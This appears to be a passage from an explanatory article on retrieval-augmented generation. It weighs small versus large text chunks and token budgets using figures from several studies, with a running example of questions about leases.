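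Li and Zhu tested a modest version in their medical study, searching 128-token pieces and giving the reader, Llama 2 13B, the 256-token chunk around each match. The average score over three tasks was 47.5, against 46.7 for searching and reading the same 256-token chunks and 47.1 for overlapping chunks. These scores are for finished answers, so they don't measure how much the search itself improved, and a gain of 0.8 points from doubling such short pieces is weak evidence about reading whole sections.

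*Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that matches the question against a document's headings, rather than pieces of its sections, and then loads the full pages under the matching headings. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that many systems index the same document by sentence, paragraph and section at once, so that both narrow and broad questions can match text of a suitable size.

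The size of the text that the reader receives still limits how many places the system can try. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) tested a search with duplicates removed on 25,050 automatically generated questions about 180 documents. The right section came first for 68.6% of the questions, was in the top five for 87.7% and was in the top ten for 92.8%. If the property manager's system uses all 4,000 tokens for the part of the lease around its best match, that match has to be right. With five sections of 800 tokens, the right section only has to be in the top five, but the reader then has four other sections to ignore.

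## Answer accuracy with a few large passages or many small ones

Small chunks make the clause easier to find, while large passages may make it easier to read correctly. The earlier formula for overall accuracy combines the two effects:

accuracy = R × a + (1 − R) × b

Here R is recall, and a and b are the reader's accuracy with and without the answer in the prompt.

In *Tessera*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 5,883 questions about Wikipedia pages and gave the reader model, Qwen3.5-4B, three chunks of up to 1,024 tokens each. The chunks contained the evidence for 72.1% of the questions. The model answered 90.7% of those correctly and 52.0% of the rest, the second figure being calculated from the published groups. Overall accuracy was therefore 79.9% (0.721 × 90.7 + 0.279 × 52.0).

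In this system, one more point of recall would add a − b, or about 0.39 points of accuracy, while one more point of reading accuracy would add R, or 0.72 points. Recall would matter more for private leases, where b is close to zero because the model has no memorized answers. With the same R and a, one more point of recall would then add 0.91 points.

The formula can overstate what better recall achieves, because questions with hard-to-find evidence may also be harder to answer. Hua and colleagues took 715 questions for which one stored chunk held all the evidence but the reader had not received it in full. Putting that chunk in third place raised accuracy from 49.1% to 78.5%, a gain of 29 points, while the formula would predict about 39. On 667 of these questions, they also tried a different chunk from the same page, which added only 2.1 points.

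### The case for large units

Jiang, Ma and Chen (2024), in *LongRAG*, made the first strong case for large passages, arguing that 100-word passages leave nearly all the work to the retriever rather than the reader. For Natural Questions, they joined related Wikipedia articles into units averaging 4,000 tokens. This reduced the corpus from 22 million passages to 600,000 units and raised recall at 1 from 52.24% to 71.69%.

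The retriever scores each unit by its best 512-token piece instead of embedding the whole unit, and this method produced the 71.7% recall. With 4,000-token pieces, recall at 1 was 54.2%, and with one vector for the entire unit it was 23.4%. The 512-token test used a different embedding model from the other two, so only the fall from 54.2% to 23.4% isolates the effect of length. Each of the 600,000 units has about 4,000 tokens, or about eight 512-token pieces, so the method searches roughly 4.7 million vectors rather than one per unit.

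The reader then received four units for Natural Questions, or eight for HotpotQA, whose questions each need two articles. Jiang and colleagues asked it for a long answer first and then had it extract a short one, because asking for the short answer directly often lowered accuracy on long inputs. The exact-match scores were:

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed-book model tested | 49.2 | 42.4 |
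| LongRAG with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.6 | 57.5 |
| LongRAG with GPT-4o | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Best system trained on the dataset | 64.0 | 68.2 |

LongRAG scored close to the trained systems with no training of its own. But Jiang and colleagues used a looser exact-match rule for LongRAG, so the comparison with older published scores somewhat favors it.

### More recall per unit, less per token

The rise in recall at 1 compares a passage of 130 tokens with a unit of 6,000. (The units that the retriever picked were longer than average.) On Natural Questions, recall at other sizes was:

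| Text given to the reader | Number | Tokens, roughly | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages | 1 | 130 | 52.24 |
| Short passages | 100 | 14,000 | 89.92 |
| Short passages | 200 | 28,000 | 91.30 |
| Whole articles | 1 | 4,000 | 69.45 |
| Whole articles | 5 | 18,000 | 85.37 |
| Whole articles | 10 | 34,000 | 88.12 |
| Grouped articles | 1 | 6,000 | 71.69 |
| Grouped articles | 4 | 25,000 | 86.30 |
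| Grouped articles | 8 | 50,000 | 88.53 |

On Natural Questions, 100 short passages contained the answer more often than eight large units did, with less than a third of the text. The true difference may be larger, since the large units' 50,000 tokens are more likely to contain the answer's words by chance. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA, where 100 short documents totaling 10,000 tokens contained both necessary articles for 74.84% of questions, compared with 74.71% for eight large units totaling 29,000 tokens.

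LongRAG therefore has higher recall for the same number of retrieved units, but not for the same number of tokens. Large units can produce better answers than the same amount of text in small units only if the reader model uses them better.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from each dataset. Large units led to more correct answers than short passages, even where the large units had lower recall. For every unit size, accuracy rose and then fell as they added text, generally peaking at about 30,000 tokens. But 200 questions is a small sample for this comparison. If two settings gave different results on 15% of the questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 5 points.

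### The break-even point

The formula shows how much better the reader has to be. Suppose that with 100 short passages it answers 65% of questions correctly when the answer is present and 30% when it is absent. With recall of 89.92%, overall accuracy is 61.5%. If large units have recall R′, they match this when the reader's accuracy on them is

a′ = b + (a − b) × R / R′

For four large units, R′ is 86.30%, and the reader needs an accuracy of about 66.5%. The last column below repeats the calculation for private documents, with b at zero:

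| Large units | Recall (%) | Accuracy needed if b is 30% | Accuracy needed if b is 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.69 | 73.9 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 86.30 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 8 | 88.53 | 65.5 | 66.0 |

With four units, an improvement of only 1.5 points is enough. GPT-4o could well have achieved that, since its overall score of 62.7% would imply a reading accuracy of 67.9% if b were 30%. But 200 questions are far too few to detect the difference, and four units contain nearly twice as much text as 100 short passages.

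Low recall is harder to justify when the reader is more accurate. If the reader answers 90% of questions correctly from short passages and b is zero, it would need 113% accuracy on a single large unit to do as well.

The same reasoning applies to the property manager's 4,000 tokens. In the earlier search of 180 documents, the right section ranked first for 68.6% of questions and in the top five for 87.7%. Suppose the reader is 95% accurate when it receives only the right section. Overall accuracy is then 65.2% with one section, and five sections do better unless the other four lower the reader's accuracy below 74.3%. In Cuconasu and colleagues' test, one hard distractor lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by only 5 to 8 points. A continuous passage of 4,000 tokens would cover more than one section, so its recall should be higher than 68.6%.

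### The same length from fewer documents

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do better with fewer, longer documents. (The first author is not the Levy of *Same Task, More Tokens*.) It used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset that pairs each question with twenty Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four contain the evidence, and the others are related distractors.

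The researchers cut the number of documents to 15, 10 and 8, and finally to only the two to four that contained the evidence. Each time, they lengthened the remaining documents with surrounding text from the same Wikipedia articles until the total length matched the original. The evidence stayed in roughly the same position. Every version contained it, so only the model's accuracy in reading the documents could change.

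The tests covered a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 families. With fewer documents, most scores improved by 5 to 10%, and the smaller models gained less than the larger ones. The exception was Qwen2, whose scores were similar at every setting and slightly higher with eight or ten documents.

The number of documents probably didn't lower accuracy by itself. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models improved as the number of documents grew. So merging documents helps when it removes competing ones. If the question is about the notice period in a warehouse lease, the rest of that lease covers things like rent and repairs, while a set of excerpts from twenty leases contains nineteen other notice periods.

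The test assumes that the retriever has already found the right documents. If the prompt contains only the café's lease and the question is about another tenant's, having no other leases to confuse the model doesn't help.

The models scored significantly higher again when they received only the supporting paragraphs. Continuous text from the right article is therefore easier for models to use than excerpts from many articles, but harder than a short prompt.

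### A longer gold passage

Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, kept the distractors the same, at about 20,000 tokens, and changed the length of the gold passage. The short version held just enough to answer the question. The medium and long versions added related material. They tested seven models on biomedical questions, maths problems and real Google queries, with the gold passage at different positions. Average accuracy rose with the length of the gold passage on all three sets. These are some of the biomedical results, in percentages:

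| Model | Short gold passage | Long gold passage | Long gold passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48 | 73 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 92 | 100 |

The short passages were easier to overlook than the long ones, but they did not lack information, since they were nearly as good when there were no distractors. Moving the short passage from the start of the prompt to near the end lowered Gemini's accuracy from 94% to 33%, while moving the long passage lowered it only from 84% to 65%. In a separate test with maths problems, the long passage kept its advantage when Bianchi and colleagues raised the distractors to about 75,000 tokens.

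A firm would probably gain less from larger chunks than these figures suggest, because the long biomedical passages included database results that repeated the answer. In one example, the position of a genetic variant appears once in the short passage and three times in the long one. A lease, by contrast, usually states its notice period only once.

The Google queries are closer to ordinary retrieval. Their gold passages came in three versions: the sentence with the answer, its paragraph, and that paragraph with four more on each side. Position mattered less on these questions than on the other two sets. But the distractors were still 100-token chunks, so the longest gold passage also stood out by its size. When a firm enlarges its chunks, by contrast, the distractors grow too.

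Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the gold passage's share of the prompt. Their experiment therefore shows that a short fact is easy to miss among long distractors, but it does not compare a few large passages with many small ones. The order of the passages also matters. Gemini did better with a short gold passage than with a long one when that passage came at the start of the prompt, where a good retriever would usually put it.

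### Whole systems at a fixed token budget

A fairer test cuts the same documents in different ways, fills the same token budget and scores the final answers. Hua and colleagues did this with 7,851 questions and the whole of English Wikipedia. A reranker ordered the chunks before Qwen3.5-4B read them. Accuracy was:

| Token budget | 1,024-token chunks | 512-token chunks | 512 tokens, overlapping |
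|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| 3,000 | 71.1 | 69.6 | 70.2 |
| 4,000 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| 6,000 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| 8,000 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| 12,000 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 71.3 |

At the property manager's budget, accuracy was 1.4 points higher with four larger chunks than with eight smaller ones, and the difference grew to 2.7 points at 12,000 tokens. Bhat and colleagues, however, had found that smaller chunks contained the answer more often for the same amount of text. One explanation is that smaller chunks more often separate a fact from the text needed to interpret it. Even with chunks of 1,024 tokens, 31% of the table cells that Hua and colleagues traced had lost their column headings.

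Their own method gives the reader the best large chunks, then uses the last part of the token budget for individual paragraphs, list items and table rows from the pages that the search found. Each small piece carries its page title and section headings. With a 4,000-token budget, replacing about a quarter of the chunk text with these small pieces raised accuracy from 71.4% to 76.1%. Using small pieces alone gave 75.0%.

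The labels account for much of the gain. In a test with three chunks, replacing the last one with labelled pieces added 4.6 points, while using the same pieces without labels added 1.8. The gain also depended on where the evidence was. Questions with evidence only in tables or information boxes gained 13.8 points, while those with evidence only in prose, like the notice clause, gained 2.4.

Small-to-big retrieval, which searched 512-token chunks and gave the reader the 1,024-token windows around them, scored 70.5%, against 70.7% for ordinary chunks.

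Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tested smaller chunks of 50 to 500 tokens with context budgets from 500 to 10,000 tokens. They used Natural Questions and one reader, Ministral-8B, with no reranker. Exact match peaked at about 2,500 tokens. A looser measure, which compares the answer's meaning with the reference's, was stable up to that length and then fell 4 to 5% by 10,000 tokens.

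Bennani and Moslonka told the reader model to reply "NONE" if the text was insufficient. It did so on about 30% of questions with a budget of 500 tokens, and on about 11% with 10,000. Exact match did not improve beyond 2,500 tokens, so the extra answers were mostly not exact matches. The model replied "NONE" more often when chunks were larger, probably because the same budget then covered fewer places in the documents. Bennani and Moslonka recommend chunks of 150 to 300 tokens and a budget of about 2,500.

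That advice may not carry over to newer reader models. Qwen3.5-4B has half as many parameters as Ministral-8B, but its accuracy was still rising slightly at 12,000 tokens with the larger chunks. The reranker may also have helped by keeping weak chunks out of the prompt. Bennani and Moslonka found that overlap between chunks made no measurable difference, while Hua and colleagues saw gains of 0.3 to 0.8 points at every budget.

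When the text budget is very small, dividing it among more passages can leave out needed facts. *ChronoDossier* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at most 1,650 characters, or roughly 400 tokens, divided among one, three or five passages from long persona descriptions. Using five passages raised recall of the right sections by 12.0 points for one model and 9.2 for the other, but the answers did not improve. Over 93 questions, the number of prompts with the key information fell from 80 to 76 for GPT-5.1 and from 80 to 77 for Sonnet, because the shorter passages left out the necessary fact more often.

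### A test with diffusion models

Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Prefilling-dLLM*, always gave the model exactly 4,096 tokens of text, divided into anything from sixteen chunks of 256 tokens to one of 4,096. The model, Dream-7B, is a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank answer and fills in the words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It also did the work of a retriever, scoring each chunk by how well the chunk predicted the question and a draft of the answer.

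When the original text was 8,000 tokens long, chunks of 256 tokens worked best, with 96.0% accuracy. For texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, chunks of 1,024 tokens worked best, with 92.0 to 95.3% accuracy. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy was again highest with chunks of 256 tokens, at 92.3%, compared with 83.0% for chunks of 1,024. Using a single chunk of 4,096 tokens gave 47.0% accuracy at 64,000 tokens and 68.0% at 128,000.

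Part of that failure comes from having only one chance to choose the right chunk, which would also affect the property manager's single passage. But Dream-7B was trained on 2,000-token texts, so a 4,096-token chunk was about twice the length it had learned to handle. Current commercial models do not have that limit, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would read one long passage.

### What a stronger reader changes

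Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, compared short and long inputs with some of the most recent models. They asked 1,452 questions about real PDF files and gave each model the three pages that a retriever ranked highest, the whole document, or only the pages with the evidence. Some of the accuracy percentages were:

| Model | Gold pages only | Top three pages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
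| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |

The strongest models were more accurate with the whole document, while weaker ones were less accurate. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well with the top three pages as with the gold pages, provided the top three included all the evidence. They lost accuracy mainly when the retriever missed a page, so giving them more text helped by raising recall. The Gemini models often cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, which more pages could not fix.

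The experiment differs from the property manager's choice in several ways. The models read images of pages, and software split any document of more than eight pages into batches and then combined the findings, so no model had to read a 100-page document at once. A third of the dataset's questions were about single-page documents, for which all three settings showed the same page. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra also had more to gain from the whole document because their retriever was weaker. It put 83% of the gold pages in its top three, compared with 88% for the retriever used with the other models.

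*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) reports results for page counts between three pages and the whole document, using Claude Sonnet and three sizes of Qwen3.5. Sending the whole document never worked better than sending the best number of retrieved pages, and sending more than about ten pages was not worth the cost. The strongest readers in *VELD-QA* might therefore have done as well with ten pages as with the whole document.

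The choice of retrieval method hardly affects accuracy when the reader is very weak. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) compared several methods on questions about long texts. Their accuracy differed by about 5 points with GPT-4o mini as the reader, but by at most 1.5 points with a reader of only 220 million parameters. The formula predicts this, since better recall raises accuracy in proportion to a − b, and a weak reader gains little when the retrieved text contains the answer. Tests with small models can therefore understate the importance of chunk size.

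### Which documents and which questions

Jiang and colleagues also tested documents that were already long. Qasper has questions about research papers averaging 4,700 tokens, and MultiFieldQA has questions about legal, government and other documents averaging 6,900. They compared 200-token passages with whole documents, and scored the overlap between the answer and the reference:

| Text given to the reader | Qasper | MultiFieldQA |
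|---|---|---|
| 10 passages | 20.6 | 47.3 |
| 100 passages | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| 200 passages | 21.9 | 50.9 |
| 1 document | 26.3 | 49.4 |
| 2 documents | 25.9 | 50.2 |
| 5 documents | 23.9 | 57.5 |
| 10 documents | 21.6 | 56.8 |

On Qasper, models answered more accurately with one whole paper than with 100 passages, even though the paper contained only about a quarter as much text. This is better evidence for large passages than the Wikipedia results, because the advantage does not depend on providing more text. On MultiFieldQA, one document did slightly worse than 100 passages, and the best result came from five documents, or about 35,000 tokens. That set has only 150 questions, so some of its differences may be due to chance.

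Qasper's questions are based on a paper's title and abstract, so a search may match those parts, but answering the questions requires the rest of the paper. A large passage would help because it can include both. It would also help with the Harbour Street lease, whose address and notice clause are on different pages.

Labels on small chunks can solve the same problem. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that retrieved chunks often lacked the heading that applied to their figures. Of the 800-character chunks, 67.4% did not include the units of measurement. Doubling chunk size from 2,000 to 4,000 characters raised accuracy with four or eight chunks and lowered it with sixteen, each time by less than 4 points. With 51 questions, 4 points are about two answers, so the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

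Stepanyan and McDermott found that the type of question matters too, though they judged the retrieved text and not the answers. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance*, also measured only retrieval. They cut books into sentences, paragraphs, pages and chapters and ran 100 test questions. Paragraphs ranked best for a maths textbook, while single sentences were far better than any other size for a narrative text. They nevertheless conclude that narrative documents tend to benefit from larger chunks, which contradicts their results.

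The size of the store and how hard it is to search can affect accuracy more than the size or number of passages. In *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 54.1% of trivia questions correctly with no passages. Five passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer raised this to 84.1%, but five from a store of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages raised it only to 55.5%. A firm that compares chunk sizes on a few sample leases may be testing a much easier search than the one its staff will use.

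### Tokens and delay

Twenty passages of 200 tokens give the model as much text to read as one passage of 4,000. Large passages increase the total when the system needs several of them to reach the same recall. Four of LongRAG's units come to 25,000 tokens, more than six times the property manager's token budget. Delay can grow faster than the token count, because comparing every token with every other takes work that grows with the square of the length.

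Adding more text also helps less and less. In *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* (2026), cutting ten retrieved passages to three saved 68% of the reader's tokens and lowered the average answer score by 5.45 points. Going from ten to twenty used 96% more tokens and added 2.39 points. Hua and colleagues gained 2.1 points by going from 3,000 to 12,000 tokens of large chunks, or roughly 430,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. That much extra text may be acceptable for questions about leases, but not for a service that answers millions of casual questions.

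A drawback of small chunks is that there are more of them to store and search. Hua and colleagues got 73% more chunks when they split Wikipedia into chunks of 512 tokens instead of 1,024.

The trade-off in chunk size is different for an agent, a model that runs several searches before it answers. *VikingRAG* (2026) reports that very small and very large chunks both increased token use and delay, because the agent had to search more often with small chunks and read more irrelevant text with large ones. Its default maximum is 1,000 tokens per chunk.

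Long documents can also use up an agent's context window before it finishes. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) compared passages with whole documents, which the system shortened if they were too long. With one retriever, gpt-oss-20b answered 51.6% of questions correctly from passages and 47.6% from documents. It searched more often with passages but was much more likely to reach an answer before filling its context window. Any question it did not finish scored zero. Passages did better with every retriever except one, an embedding model whose training had included much longer documents.
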